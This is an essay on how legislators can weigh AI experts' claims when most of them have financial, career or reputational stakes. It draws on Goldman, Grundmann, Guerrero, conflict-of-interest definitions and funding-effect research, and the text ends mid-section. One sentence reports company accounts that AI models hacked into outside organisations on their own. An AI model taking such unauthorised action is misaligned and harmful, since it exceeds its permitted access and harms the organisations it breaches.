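# How policymakers can identify trustworthy AI experts when most have a stake in the answer

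## The problem of choosing between experts one cannot check

Governments that make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on experts, because few officials know enough to judge technical claims about it. The experts disagree, even about whether AI could end human life. Most of them also stand to gain or lose from what governments decide. Some run AI companies or invest in them, while others live on grants or have built their reputations on a particular answer. So most officials have to judge the experts' knowledge and honesty without being able to check their claims.

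A legislator who followed the AI debate in September 2026 would have found two prominent experts disagreeing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for a slowdown across the leading AI companies and warned of an existential threat to society, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, had "zero concerns" about human extinction and thought Amodei "deluded", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Both men have long records in AI research. Each also has money and standing at stake, since Amodei sells AI systems and LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs.

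Some legislators admit that they cannot settle this problem. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Ralph Norman, a Republican member of the US House, on whether Congress should act before the end of the year: "It's too complex a subject." It also reports that his colleague Jimmy Patronis doubted that Congress had the expertise to direct an emerging technology at all.

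### What the novice lacks

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard philosophical account of this problem, which he called the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one of two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. He rules out studying until the novice is also an expert, because most people lack the time, money or ability to do that before they have to decide.

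An expert, such as a machine-learning researcher, can compare a colleague's statements with what she already knows and trust him more the better they match. Novices cannot do this because they have no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to judge an expert by. A legislator who tried anyway would end up trusting whichever expert shared his hunches, and laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive, as Grundmann points out in *Experts*, a later reply to Goldman.

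Policymakers differ in how much of what an expert tells them they can check. Troy Downing, a Republican congressman who once worked as a research scientist at New York University's Courant Institute, can presumably evaluate more of an AI briefing than most of his colleagues can, but he is still a novice about any claim he has to take on trust.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field, more than most people hold and enough to meet some absolute standard, and who has the skill to reach true answers to new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without this knowledge, and vice versa. Taken strictly, the definition awkwardly implies that if two people disagree about the main questions in a field and one is largely wrong, that person was never an expert, however well read. Goldman therefore allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers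 anyone who knows the evidence thoroughly and knows what the leading researchers make of it.

Grundmann thinks true belief is the wrong test of expertise. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get correct answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max has many true beliefs about the subject, but he is not a mathematician. A well-briefed lobbyist is in a similar position. Grundmann defines an expert as someone who has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is good enough at both to be competent in absolute terms. This definition fits the legislator's situation better because LeCun and Amodei can both be experts even though at least one of them is wrong.

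The absolute bar for expertise matters more for AI than for engine repair. Grundmann's example of a man who was never an expert is the phrenologist Franz Gall, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull. An official might likewise ask whether anyone is competent to forecast an AI catastrophe. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in October 2026 former AI insiders warned the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. The companies may have been evasive, or it may be that nobody knows the figure, in which case an official choosing between experts on that point would be choosing between guesses.

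### Claims a novice can and cannot check

A novice can check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls such statements exoteric. A statement is esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Technical vocabulary makes some statements esoteric, but a novice may also understand a sentence perfectly and have no way to assess it. This is the case for much of the public argument about AI. Anyone can understand the sentence "AI will escape human control", so it is easy to forget that understanding it does not help in judging whether it is true.

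Laypeople can eventually check some claims that only experts can check now. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, which only an astronomer can predict today but anyone there will be able to observe on the day. Some claims about AI will also become checkable by a certain date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies were working to automate all of their research. He put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50% (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). By 2029 senators should have a fair idea whether this happened, though a single outcome is little evidence of whether a 50% forecast was sound.

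A warning that AI could cause human extinction has no set date on which policymakers can check it. If the pessimists are right, nobody will be left to confirm it, and ten safe years would be about as consistent with a small risk as with no risk. Other claims are esoteric only because someone keeps the evidence private. Kokotajlo also told the senators that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. A legislator with access to the companies' records could check that claim without any training in computer science.

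### Five sources of evidence

For the esoteric remainder, Goldman lists five things a novice can look at instead of the claim:

- The arguments each expert gives, including how well each one answers the other.
- Agreement from other experts with one side or the other.
- Appraisals of the two experts by people who know the field, of which degrees and other credentials are a special case.
- Evidence of interests and biases that might distort what an expert believes or reports.
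- The experts' track records, meaning how often each was right about earlier questions.

Each of these five kinds of evidence has problems. Agreement adds weight only to the extent that the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five when a novice can get them, but they are often unavailable. Grundmann doubts that track records help outside a few predictive sciences and relies instead on broad agreement among scientists. For a legislator choosing between Amodei and LeCun, though, evidence about interests is the easiest to get, because it is easier to find out who pays an expert than whether the expert is right. Several members of Congress turned to that evidence first.

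### When every expert has a stake

Goldman's advice about interests applies to a fairly easy case, in which a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other reason to prefer either. He says the novice should then trust the rival more. He concedes that both experts often have interests that compromise their credibility, but says a clear difference between them still carries some weight.

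Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations that meet four conditions. First, one party knows much less than the other, and both are aware of it. Second, the gap comes from the other party's expertise. Third, the expert's interests do not fully match the listener's. Fourth, this mismatch gives the listener at least some reason not to trust the expert completely. Patients face this situation with doctors, car owners face it with mechanics, and policymakers face it in nearly every briefing on AI policy.

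Philosophers writing about testimony have mostly considered cases like a stranger giving directions, where the listener has no special reason for doubt and may simply believe what he hears. Guerrero argues that this default doesn't hold in strategic settings, where the listener needs positive grounds for belief, such as evidence about the speaker's incentives, reliability and honesty. The expert also knows that the listener can hardly test the claim.

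The other change concerns disclosure. Guerrero thinks experts should still declare their interests as a minimum, but where every expert has a stake, the declaration "will not be any kind of news". Suppose the legislator learns that Amodei runs an AI company, that LeCun runs another, and that the standing of Kokotajlo's nonprofit depends on its forecasts. These facts would hold whether each man was right or wrong, so the mere existence of a stake cannot help her choose between them. The size of a stake might help, and so might its direction, since some people argue against their own interests. Guerrero grants that it may be useful to know which of two experts has more reason to mislead, but this does not show that the less compromised one deserves belief.

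A stake in the answer can also encourage accuracy. Guerrero notes that the best way to make a name may be to become the most reliable source in a field. A forecaster whose career depends on reputation has a reason to exaggerate if alarm brings attention, but also to be accurate if people later check the forecasts.

### Competence and honesty

It helps an official to separate four questions, as Guerrero does: whether a person is an expert in the field, whether she is more expert than her rival, whether she believes that what she says is the truest thing she can say on the matter, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. The first two concern competence and the third concerns honesty. The fourth depends on both, but they are not enough, because a competent and sincere expert can still be biased without noticing it.

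Officials need separate evidence of an expert's competence and honesty, because evidence of one does little to establish the other. A doctorate is evidence of training, but it is almost no evidence of candour. Grundmann points out that a vested interest counts against relying on an expert's judgement, but that the absence of one does not make anybody an expert.

A German television debate in January 2019 shows how hard it can be for an audience to judge competence alone. Two professors disagreed about nitrogen oxides, the exhaust gases that prompted proposed bans on diesel cars. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, disputed the harm done by low levels of the gases, while Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist, defended the official limit. Köhler was quick and had common sense on his side, Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited numbers, and viewers were left confused. Yet Wichmann did research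 on the toxic effects of these gases, and Köhler, a hospital director, had never done any. Grundmann attributes the confusion to the audience mistaking a neighbouring expertise for the relevant one, not to money or bad faith. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where a person may know a great deal about building models and much less about labour markets or war.

Guerrero's signs of dishonesty include faking data, misrepresenting opponents, withholding unwelcome results and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. A novice can sometimes spot these, especially when journalists have investigated.

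Downing's response to the AI executives confuses whether they are sincere with whether they are right about the danger. Anyone "crying gloom and doom", he said, could stop the work "in their own shops, so there's something else going on there". It is fair to question their sincerity, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to its rivals, and Amodei had asked for a slowdown across all the leading companies. Even if Downing were right about the executives' motives, that would not show whether the danger is real.

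### Stake, conflict of interest and bias

A stake is anything an expert gains or loses depending on what others come to believe, such as money, funding, access, career or reputation. Nearly everyone who knows enough about AI to advise a government has one.

A conflict of interest is narrower than a stake in the answer. The usual definition comes from medicine, where a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, set it out in 2009. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes the primary interest as whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as patients' welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include financial gain,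 advancement, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting than the rest.

In AI, a government adviser's primary interest is to give an accurate account of what a system can do and how it might fail. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company always has a stake in its success. That stake creates a conflict of interest when a regulator asks her to review the company's safety tests, but probably not when she explains to the regulator how a neural network learns.

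On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not the shares sway her, so pointing it out is not a judgment of her character. The committee left motives out for practical reasons, since outsiders can seldom establish them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most of the people affected are novices who cannot judge an expert's work, and those who can may manage it only after the harm is done. This is why it is not enough to reply, as experts sometimes do, that people should judge the work and ignore the interests. A conflict is more severe when undue influence is more likely or could do more damage.

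Bias, finally, is a fixed view or leaning that need not benefit the person who holds it, such as a distrust of all large companies or an expectation that every new technology will turn out well. Goldman groups interests and biases together, but they call for different handling. A regulator can use a form to ask about shareholdings and replace the engineer with a reviewer who owns no shares, but the form will not reveal a bias. Goldman warns that a bias is hardest to detect when a whole discipline shares it, because the other experts a novice might consult will have it too.

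### Two opposite mistakes

An official can go wrong by believing an interested party too readily. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap that large is a reason to be cautious about any single favourable report from a company. It does not show which reports are faulty, and part of it could arise if companies mostly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

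The opposite mistake is to reject a sound claim because of who made it. In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said of the AI leaders who warn of one that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang's own claim could be dismissed on the same grounds, since an AI slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. A legislator who accepted both dismissals would have neither side to listen to and would still have to vote. She would also lose the advice of most people with inside knowledge of the systems, since they usually gained it by working at an AI company.

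Suspicion of an expert's motives can be reasonable but prove little. Brad Knott, a House Republican, was wary of big businesses that use government to suppress competition. Companies do that, but the AI companies did not all want the same rules. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups doubted them. The critics thought the talks risked letting the industry police itself. A shared commercial motive does not easily explain both companies' positions.

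Policymakers can regulate too much or too little whether they wrongly trust self-interested experts or wrongly dismiss them, so neither habit is safe. They may impose needless rules if they trust a false alarm or dismiss a sound reassurance, and may leave a real hazard alone if they trust a false reassurance or dismiss a sound alarm. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, took a different line from Downing and Knott by pointing to events. He said there had been "warning shots", days after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had hacked into outside organisations on their own. Those reports also came from interested parties, but the affected organisations could check their own systems.

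## What AI experts stand to gain or lose

Experts who advise governments on AI have stakes that differ greatly in size and favour different conclusions. Some own shares worth millions of dollars. Others depend on a company for computing power, on a foundation for a salary, or on readers who pay to hear that AI is deadly or that it is a con.

### Shares and salaries

The largest stakes are shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its 5,300 employees then held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. If the total includes the seven co-founders, everyone else averaged about $17.5 million. Each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth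 about $19.9 billion at the listing price, based on the share count from the company's filing reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of a founder's stake by about $240 million.

Suppose an Anthropic employee testifies to a Senate committee about AI safety. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of the staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so she will probably still own most of hers when investors react to what Congress does. Her shares will do best if people conclude that Anthropic's AI is extremely capable and that the company can control it, and badly if they conclude that AI is overrated or so dangerous that governments must halt it. Arguing for a halt would also put her salary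 at risk. Staff and investors at OpenAI or Nvidia have much the same incentives.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a donation worth $112 billion at the listing price. They would still have a personal stake, because each would keep about $4 billion, and the causes they support would receive more if the share price held up. They would also keep their voting control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the board.

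### Company money in universities

An official who wants an adviser without shares in AI companies may turn to a university. But AI research needs data and computing power that few universities can afford, and the companies have plenty of both.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), an early warning about industry funding from Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies once did. It argued that both industries used research money to look socially responsible, influence what scientists chose to study, and find academics who might be useful to them. The comparison shows that technology companies have the means to sway academics, but it is weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

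In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) counted industry ties in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They took 58,687 papers from the field's main archive and identified company affiliations by looking for brand names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". At least one author worked for a company in 27.65% of the papers, and the share passed a third in 2024. Such papers were more common at prestigious conferences than at small ones, making up 35% of papers at one of the two biggest conferences and 18% at workshops. Only 2.68% of all the papers came entirely from company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with academics.

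*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) looked at funding instead of employment, using acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the study, large technology companies funded about 10%, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. Company-funded papers had disproportionate influence, with 12% reaching a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with none.

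The two figures differ mainly because a company can employ one of a paper's authors without being acknowledged as a funder. Both counts also omit interests that would matter to an official, such as a professor's shares or consulting work. But Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, which is broader than the definition used in medicine. Under the medical definition, a Google employee who helps write a paper on Finnish grammar would hardly have a conflict, despite having a stake in AI's success. Neither team tested whether company money changes what researchers find.

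It is hard to say which conclusions these ties favour. Anthropic offers researchers on rare diseases up to $50,000 in credits for its AI system, Claude, but a biologist who accepts them has no obvious reason to play down AI's dangers. Anthropic also funds research on AI's economic effects, and an economist who hopes for another grant has some reason not to publish a finding that would embarrass the company. An academic who relies on government grants has a stake too, because they gain if officials decide that AI matters enough to study, whether as a threat or an opportunity.

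### Donors to safety groups

Many organisations that warn about AI catastrophe depend on donations. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a prominent funder. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Pollard puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, spread over global health, animal welfare and other causes as well as AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, listed some of the AI-related grants. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known letter about extinction risk, received $5.2 million. The think tank RAND received $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for work on biological threats. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million and had almost no other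 funder.

A group that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would lose its purpose, and probably its funding, if everyone came to think the danger was small, so it has a stake in people being alarmed. Its donors may also have a stake in Anthropic's success. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. He told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he gave the whole holding away so as not to profit from it. Pollard says it went to an undisclosed nonprofit, but the Washington Examiner says it went to Moskovitz's own charity.

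The budgets of safety groups may soon depend more on Anthropic's share price. When employees donate their shares, the company adds shares of its own, and some of the proceeds will presumably go to AI safety. A group that relied on such gifts would do best if the public believed that AI was dangerous and that Anthropic was handling it well. It would have less to gain from arguing that Anthropic should close.

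Organisations that test or rate AI systems raise the same worry. An anonymous newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round. SaferAI scores companies on their safety practices and ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, which one would not expect if its funding had biased its ratings. METR, which tests new models, has spread its funding across several foundations but still depends on the companies for access to their models. The article contradicts itself on how much Coefficient Giving has spent, so its claims need checking against tax filings before officials rely on them.

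### Fellows and officials

Some people in government have a stake too. An official who owns AI shares gains from whatever raises their price, which will often mean light rules and large public contracts. Two disputes in Washington involved a less direct stake, that of staff whose pay or previous job depended on a donor with money in an AI company.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Politico found Horizon fellows working for the three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence for advanced AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this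 a conflict of interest because the fellows might help write laws affecting companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or steer fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided". Blumenthal's office said he made his own decisions. Politico also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

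Stretton was right that the donor's money reached the fellows directly, as salary. The supposed link between Anthropic's profits and a fellow's advice was much less direct, and no fellow grew richer through Horizon when Anthropic's value rose. If the programme did sway Congress, it probably did so by bringing in people who already worried about catastrophe, which would be a bias rather than a conflict of interest.

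The second dispute began with the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026). Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that AI companies were using this kind of hiring to shape policy from the inside. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", that he answered only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner also asked RAND, which Matheny now runs, for his comment, but printed none. RAND had told Politico in 2023 that Matheny had no financial interest in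 Anthropic, although at the time he sat on the trust that helps govern the company.

The evidence against Buchanan is weaker than the evidence about Horizon. Georgetown kept paying him while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed it each month, so no donor bore the cost. Anthropic's later support for the chip limits shows that the policy suited the company, but not that the company obtained it. The Examiner itself points out that donors often pick people who already agree with them.

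### Political money

Although election spending goes to politicians, it shows which policies an expert's employer or investors think are worth paying for. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It supports a single national framework that would override stricter state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC would also help counter the case for regulation made by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field.

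Most of the money raised by the super PAC Leading the Future came from four people. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to a filing described by the news site NOTUS. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) records another $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm in February 2026. In April the group said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but the filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* add up to $80.8 million. Some of the difference may be held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The group also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this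 broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

A rival network, Public First, campaigns for tighter rules. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and a second gift in July that brought the total to $40 million. The company barred the use of either gift in elections. Many people had assumed the money could be used that way, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) nevertheless names Anthropic among donors who gave over $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates". The Center campaigns against big money in politics, so it has a stake in reporting a large total. But the restricted gifts can still help the network in elections, because a group that pays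 for public education with Anthropic's money can save other donations for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

This spending gives legislators a stake of their own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature, lost. Any member of Congress who read those figures would see that believing the wrong expert could put their seat at risk. The threat may be weaker than it looks, since *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans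 whom AI super PACs backed in November lost.

### Critics and forecasters

Critics of the AI industry also have stakes, though usually much smaller ones. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either pair would find it hard to say publicly that the other was right. A consultant who sells advice on AI risk, or a newsletter writer whose subscribers came for scepticism, is in the same position. All of them have an incentive to stand by what they have already said in public, and it grows each time they repeat it.

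Academic critics compete for attention too. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Politico that talk of extinction was distracting Congress from the harm AI does now, such as bias and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. His work would gain standing if Congress concentrated on present harms, but that is no reason to think he is wrong.

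Criticism can also damage a person's career. Bosten and Kleinberg cite the case of Timnit Gebru, who said in 2020 that Google had fired her over a paper on the faults of language models. Google said she had resigned.

### Which way a stake pulls

Unlike most of the stakes discussed so far, an AI company's own stake often doesn't clearly favour one conclusion. A company gains from reassurance if this brings lighter rules and calmer customers. It may also gain from alarm, because a product that could endanger humanity sounds powerful, which can attract investment, and because strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than the company itself.

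People disagree about which companies AI licensing would benefit. Raji argued that it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. Levine argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would instead burden those two companies and spare start-ups. Both arguments depend on details such as where the law sets its threshold and how much compliance costs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in 2023 because they looked "like picking winners".

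Positions have changed since then. Anthropic now wants governments to be able to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which comes fairly close to licensing. It says that such rules mean more scrutiny for companies like itself, and it would apply transparency rules only to the developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors. Those transparency rules would restrain a large company less if it was already complying. At OpenAI, Altman had asked for licences, and Brockman then helped to fund the campaign against stricter regulation. A senator could not have worked out which of these policies an expert's stake favoured just from knowing that the expert worked for OpenAI.

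The same document can be suspected of both exaggerating and understating danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing for investors warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A cynic could call that advertising, though companies list dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to look like a normal business. Both suspicions are plausible, and they would lead an official to correct Anthropic's statements in opposite directions.

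## How far to discount an interested expert, and what disclosure achieves

After working out what an expert stands to gain, an official still has to decide how much to discount the expert's claims. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with other studies.

### How large the funding effect is

The "funding effect" is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that company-sponsored analyses of cancer drugs were less often unfavourable than nonprofit-sponsored ones. The study covered only 44 analyses, all about whether a drug was worth its price, and just one of the 20 with company sponsors was unfavourable. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

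In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a wider gap among 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Differences in the quality of the articles did not explain the gap. This is probably close to the worst case, because a review leaves a lot to its author's judgement, including which studies to trust, and tobacco companies were deliberately paying for doubt.

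The average effect in medicine is much smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better at hiding from participants who was getting which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often.

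Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies test more effective drugs and also compare them with weaker rivals, and both habits distort a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, therefore concluded too quickly that the Cochrane figures could only mean that company funding biases results. He reasoned that other funders have no reason to skew results in one direction.

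Oostrom avoided this problem by looking at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

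The effect also depends on how much freedom researchers have. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical meta-analyses published between 1998 and 2023. In observational studies, where researchers do not control who gets the treatment, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry sponsorship, but the difference was much smaller in randomised trials. Much of what officials hear about AI is forecasts and arguments, which leave an expert even more freedom than an observational study does. Bosten and Kleinberg counted company ties in AI research without testing whether they change the findings, so the medical figures are only a rough guide.

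Public bodies can have a funding effect too. Barrios and colleagues cite one study which found that central bank economists report larger benefits from quantitative easing, which central banks carry out, than other economists do. Another found that government-funded studies report larger economic benefits from government spending than other studies do.

In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle tested whether newspapers and magazines gave better reviews to films from studios owned by the same parent company. They found no bias, and could rule out even a small one. One possible reason is that readers can see the film and judge the reviewer for themselves.

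A second negative result is weaker evidence than it looks. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Yet 32 of the 40 company-sponsored trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 that had other sponsors. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

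### How it arises without fraud

A company that wants favorable results rarely has to invent them, because it can start by choosing which question to study. Coca-Cola has funded research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but the research draws attention away from sugar. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial distraction" and argues that social media companies do the same when they support research on why users share false stories rather than on how the platform spreads them.

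Sismondo lists further choices in the design of a study: the rival treatment, the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the outcome measured. Merck used most of these to improve the published trial results for its painkiller rofecoxib. Each choice may look reasonable on its own, which helps explain why standard checks for bias miss the effect.

A company can also fund researchers whose methods already tend to give the answer it wants, without trying to influence them. Drug companies once did this with heart specialists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money helped many of them become prominent. Such a researcher can truthfully say that funding never changed her mind. The funding effect comes from which scientists can afford to do a lot of research, so an official won't detect it by asking about her integrity.

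Finally, somebody decides which trials to publish. Oostrom found that this choice explained most of the effect in psychiatric trials, since the effect shrank when she included unpublished trials. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a trial that went badly.

Companies often do more than fund a study. According to Sismondo, drug companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most of the trials they sponsor, even when independent academics are listed as authors. An official should therefore ask who controlled a study as well as who paid for it.

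### When the company also holds the data

A technology company that faces regulation also owns the data on what its product does, so its critics often can't run the equivalent of an independent drug trial, even if they can raise the money. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but they can't see unreleased versions, training records or usage logs unless the company lets them.

Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election shows how this can spoil a careful study. The researchers registered their plans in advance, as drug researchers do. But during the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which became public only later. The measures reduced harmful content on the platform while the researchers were measuring its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in factories only while somebody measures the pollution.

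They also accuse Meta's researchers of using different standards for good and bad news. One internal study of well-being counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 10% of the time. The election studies used a stricter standard. Leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, a result that chance would produce 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers did not count this as significant, though it would have passed the looser test. Whether the result counted as significant therefore depended on a choice of standard that few officials would notice. This does not show that anyone picked a standard to suit the result, because the correction is good practice and different teams ran the two studies.

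### Working out a discount

An official who suspects bias can decide how far to discount an expert's claim by asking how likely the expert would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Goldman uses the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to work out what an extra expert's agreement is worth. It works just as well for one expert with a stake.

Suppose an official has no idea whether an AI system is safe and puts the chance that it is at 50%. An independent expert then examines it. She has an 80% chance of saying "safe" if the system is safe, and a 30% chance if it is not. If she says "safe", the official should raise that estimate to 80 ÷ (80 + 30), or 73%.

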